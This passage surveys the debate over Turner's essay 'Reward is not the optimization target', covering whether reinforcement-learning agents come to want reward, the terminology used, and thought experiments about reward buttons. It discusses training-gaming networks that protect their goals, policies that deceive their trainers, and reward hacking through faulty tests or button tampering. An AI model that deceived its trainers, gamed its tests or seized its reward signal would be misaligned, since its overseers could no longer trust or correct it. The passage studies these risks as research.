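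Turner suspected that he and Ngo had different standards for whether people understood the point. Turner required that they not regularly say things that contradicted it, while Ngo might be satisfied if they gave the right answer when pressed. In a later discussion, Turner compared the problem to an economist who can do the algebra of expected value but buys a lottery ticket every week.

This evidence comes mostly from private conversations, so other people cannot check it. It also does not cleanly separate confusion from disagreement. Paul Christiano, for example, described the training process correctly and still expected it to favour policies that aim at reward. Turner was unsure whether the two of them saw the matter the same way. One commenter asked Turner how saying that Alice is confused about something differed from saying that she disagrees with him about it, and thought the first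 put unfair pressure on onlookers to take his side.

Van Merwijk had a good argument that he and his co-authors understood the mechanism in 2019. Their paper warns of a network that performs well in training in order to protect its goal. He said that nobody could understand this warning without seeing that training strengthens the computations already in the network, including the one that models how training works. He did not claim that the paper explained this well. In his experience, a reader who fails to get an idea from an explanation works it out alone, writes a new explanation, and concludes that the old one lacked the insight. Another reader then does the same with the new explanation.

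He thought Turner was the second person, and cited Turner's complaint as evidence. If people read Turner's explanation, said they agreed and kept making the same mistakes, they hadn't understood it either. Both men's wording was slightly inaccurate, because they described reward as reinforcing existing computations, a description Turner corrected in November 2022.

Turner later reread Mikulik's essay and was pleasantly surprised by its hedges and its treatment of the subject. He accepted that at least some people had understood these points before him, but added that other things had lowered his opinion of how well people understood them.

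### Two targets in *Reward is Enough*

Turner's public evidence that experts had missed the point included *Reward is Enough* (2021), a paper by Richard Sutton and other prominent reinforcement learning researchers. Its hypothesis is that the objective of maximizing reward is enough to drive behaviour with most or all of the attributes of intelligence, including perception, language and generalization. Turner called this obviously wrong. He had spent 15 minutes looking for anyone in the field who had replied that reward is not the optimization target, and had found nobody.

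Ngo asked Turner which claim in the paper he disagreed with, because Ngo thought its summary was consistent with Turner's essay. The answer depends on whether the training program or the robot is doing the maximizing. Suppose the company trains its trash robot in more and more complicated buildings, and the training program keeps adjusting the network to earn more button presses. To keep improving, the robot might have to recognise hundreds of kinds of litter, ask people whether they have finished with a cup, and remember who dislikes being asked. The training program would then have produced perception, language and some social skill by optimizing for reward, even if the robot wanted only clean floors. Turner has no reason to object to this, but he would object to the hypothesis that the robot develops these abilities because it wants reward.

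The paper's summary refers to "agents with powerful reinforcement learning algorithms", which suggests that it counts the training program as part of the agent, as Sutton's textbook often does. Turner reread the paper and admitted that he had misunderstood part of it. He wrote that he had not put enough effort into reading other people charitably, and he provisionally withdrew his comment. He still disagreed with parts of the paper and thought that Sutton and his co-authors did not understand the key points.

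To avoid the ambiguity, Ngo refers to the algorithm's target and the policy's target, never the agent's. He predicted that reinforcement learning researchers would mostly give sensible answers if asked in those terms. At the 2023 workshop, Yoshua Bengio first answered that reinforcement learning probably did not yet produce agents that maximize reward, which fits this prediction. His 2025 paper fits it less well because it attributes the pursuit of reward to the trained agent.

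The word "reward" is also ambiguous. One reader often said that reinforcement learning makes an AI want reward, but felt that hardly anyone believed an AI would care about literal reward. The reader compared this to evolution, which nobody expects to make people spend their days copying their DNA in test tubes. On reflection, the reader thought that some people might believe an AI would care about literal reward.

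Even the title *Utility ≠ Reward* has two meanings. Mikulik meant that a trained system's goal can differ from the reward used to train it. A reader pointed out that others already used the same words for a contrast Daniel Dewey had drawn in 2011, between an agent that cares about the state of the world and one that cares about its reward signal. Another reader proposed separating three things: the quantity that training selects for, the signal inside the agent that stands in for it, and whatever the agent ends up wanting. For example, a rat that presses a lever to stimulate its own brain seeks the signal. It does not try to convince itself that it has many descendants, although evolution selected for descendants.

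### What the older picture took for granted

Lawrence Chan, a safety researcher who had been a doctoral student at CHAI, gave the fullest account of why people so easily assumed that a policy shares its training algorithm's target. A supporter of Turner had claimed that the LessWrong community completely missed a simple reading of the mathematics, in which reward only sets how strongly each episode changes the network. Chan disagreed. He had heard people describe policy gradient methods in roughly this way since 2016, and had put the same description on slides for a course he taught. He thought people made mistakes despite knowing how the update worked, partly because "optimized for", "optimizing for" and "optimal for" are hard to keep apart in conversation.

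Tic-tac-toe shows the difference between being optimal for a goal, optimizing for it, and being optimized for it. A printed sheet that lists the best reply to every position is optimal for avoiding defeat, but it isn't trying to do anything. A beginner who wants to win is optimizing for winning but doesn't play optimally. A training program can spend hours optimizing a network for winning, while the network still plays poorly and may have no goal at all.

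Training optimizes the trash robot's network for button presses, and the optimal policy for button presses is to sit beside the button and keep pressing it. This does not mean the robot will have that policy, or that it is looking for ways to get the button pressed. Chan thought Nick Bostrom had mistakenly treated an agent that training had optimized for reward as if it were optimal for reward. An agent that takes over its reward signal gets more reward than one that does its task, but training does not generally find the best possible policy.

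Chan also recalled the reasons people gave in 2017 and 2018 for reasoning about optimal agents, which were fairly good at the time. People at MIRI told him that anyone who could not reason about optimal agents would be very confused about real ones, so the optimal case should come first. The optimal case is also often easier to analyse, because the problem alone determines which policies are best, while an imperfect policy also depends on how it came about. Many people then forgot that the agents they were studying differed from the agents they were worried about.

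Others thought that an ideal agent was a better guide to very capable future systems than the weak systems of the day were. They were in effect assuming that trained agents, as they improve, come closer to the ideal agent in what they want as well as in how well they reason. Chan thought the argument had become harder to defend since GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, because current systems had become a better guide to future ones.

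People also expected advanced AI to choose its actions by searching for high reward. The most celebrated systems of the mid-2010s were DQN, which learned Atari games by estimating the future reward from each action, and DeepMind's Go programs. Each has a component that searches for actions with a high learned score. If powerful AI had developed along those lines, people could naturally have thought of it as an explicit reward optimizer, although a learned score can still miss some ways of getting reward.

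A colleague once told Turner that reinforcement learning aims to find optimal policies. Turner replied that this focus was left over from methods that kept a table of values for a tiny problem, where a program could find the best policy in a reasonable time. Another commenter took a middle position, that training produces agents that approximately maximize reward in states they can easily reach during training. His example of a state out of reach was a Bitcoin blockchain 20 million blocks long, when the real one had fewer than 750,000. If this commenter is right, the older view of agents as reward maximizers works fairly well for predicting behavior in familiar situations, but poorly for predicting what the robot would do with a button it has never been near.

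### What the essay took for granted

Chan also warned of the opposite mistake. Someone who learns that policy gradient methods just make high-reward episodes more likely may conclude that these methods can never produce a system that searches for ways to reach a goal. He compared this to the belief that a program trained to predict text can only be a statistical parrot. Turner did not go that far, but his prediction also had unstated premises.

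One unstated assumption was that an agent begins training without a useful concept of reward. In *Reward is not the optimization target*, Turner asked why a robot early in training, working in a blue room, would think about putting trash away to get reward rather than to make the wall blue. The comparison is fair for a robot that starts from random weights, which has no more reason to think about one than the other. It is poor for a language model, because the model's score depends on its answers, while the wall stays blue whatever the robot does. Turner has since withdrawn his argument about early training as it applies to language models.

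The essay also assumed that reward closely tracks the task, as Christiano complained. An exchange between Turner and Matthew Gray, another LessWrong contributor, shows why this matters. Gray thought training would strengthen even a weak tendency to seek reward, and that the first time the network considered trying harder for reward, it would probably get hooked. Turner replied that if an agent already grabs and licks any lollipop it sees, that habit earns the reward. Training then has little left to improve, so a new tendency to think about reward gets almost no reinforcement.

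The reply works when a habit already earns full reward, as with the lollipops. It works much less well for a coding model with faulty tests, because training will keep favouring behaviour that exploits the tests.

Charlie Steiner, another commenter, asked how far reward could diverge from task performance before Turner's conclusion changed, and suggested an experiment whose outcome they could bet on. An agent in a small grid world does a simple task near its starting point. An automatic system then sets a pattern of buttons elsewhere in the grid, and the final pattern determines the reward. In 99 per cent of episodes the system sets the pattern that matches how well the agent did its task, and in the rest it sets one at random. The agent can also walk over and change the buttons, but the rule that links patterns to rewards is hard to guess.

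Steiner expected an agent trained by ordinary gradient descent to learn the task and never touch the buttons if careless changes usually led to a very bad reward. If careless changes did little harm, he expected a sizeable fraction of such agents to start playing with the buttons and gradually learn to set them well. He expected a sizeable fraction of planning agents like EfficientZero to learn this even when careless changes were harmful, and Agent57, a DeepMind program designed to explore persistently, to do better still. Turner said these predictions sounded somewhat like ones he would make.

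Turner and Steiner disagreed about what this meant for a real reward button. Turner still held that an agent kept away from the button until it understood what the button did would not want to press it. Steiner replied that Agent57 or a successor would press it once it worked out how. He thought the changes that let programs succeed at *Montezuma's Revenge*, an Atari game in which rewards are rare, are very similar to those that make an agent act as if reward really motivates it. Turner had not studied Agent57 but doubted that it would behave that way in the cases he had in mind.

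The 2022 claim assumes that an agent largely controls its own exploration. But agents that explore too little get stuck on hard problems, so engineers have strong reasons to make an agent try things it would otherwise avoid, which could include pressing the reward button.

Ngo found another premise in a sentence that originally said reward does not "magically" spawn thoughts about reward and reinforce them. He called this a straw man, arguing that a sufficiently intelligent policy will know about its reward anyway, and will think about it a lot if it is deceiving its trainers. Turner agreed, changed "magically" to "automatically", and explained that he had meant that such thoughts do not automatically become a goal.

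Ngo then asked what separates wanting reward as a means from wanting it for its own sake. If, as everyone agrees, a clever agent will often want reward as a means to something else, training will repeatedly reinforce that want. He argued that this makes it plausible that the agent will come to want reward for its own sake, unless the two kinds of want form in very different ways. In people the line between them is often unclear, as when someone who began saving money to buy a house keeps saving after buying it. Turner's prediction concerns only what agents want for its own sake, so he needs to explain why an agent that wants reward as a means would not come to want it for its own sake.

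### How readers took the claim

Readers have taken *Reward is not the optimization target* to support claims of very different strength. A post answering it in September 2022, *Reward IS the Optimization Target*, now has a score of −2 on LessWrong. The site's list of posts that link to the original essay runs to July 2026. After Gwern Branwen told one reader that the essay was misleading, the reader asked for a theorem or paper showing that people and language models do optimize reward, and posted the question separately in October 2024. Another commenter doubted that the question had a yes-or-no answer and compared it to asking whether a training method converges, which depends on the details.

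Olli Järviniemi writes in his review for LessWrong's vote on the posts of 2022 that he first met the idea through *Risks from Learned Optimization* and popular accounts of it. He could repeat its vocabulary but remained confused until he read Turner's essay some months later. This is some evidence for Turner's view that the earlier explanations had not made the idea clear, and it also fits van Merwijk's description of how people credit whichever explanation worked for them.

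Järviniemi thought some people did believe that reward is an agent's goal by definition or by design, and that the essay was right to correct them. He had some sympathy with critics who said Turner went a bit too far and had actual arguments for expecting agents to maximize reward. But he did not think those arguments rebutted the basic point that changing how an agent thinks is different from giving it a goal.

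He later withdrew the review. When asked why, he said he had felt unsure of himself because he did not know the details of the training algorithms people used, and that he had been conforming to people who disagreed with Turner on related topics. He now considered the withdrawal an overreaction, since it was still not true by definition that agents pursue reward. He restored the review and added his clarification, because a casual reader could have concluded that he thought reward-seeking was unlikely.
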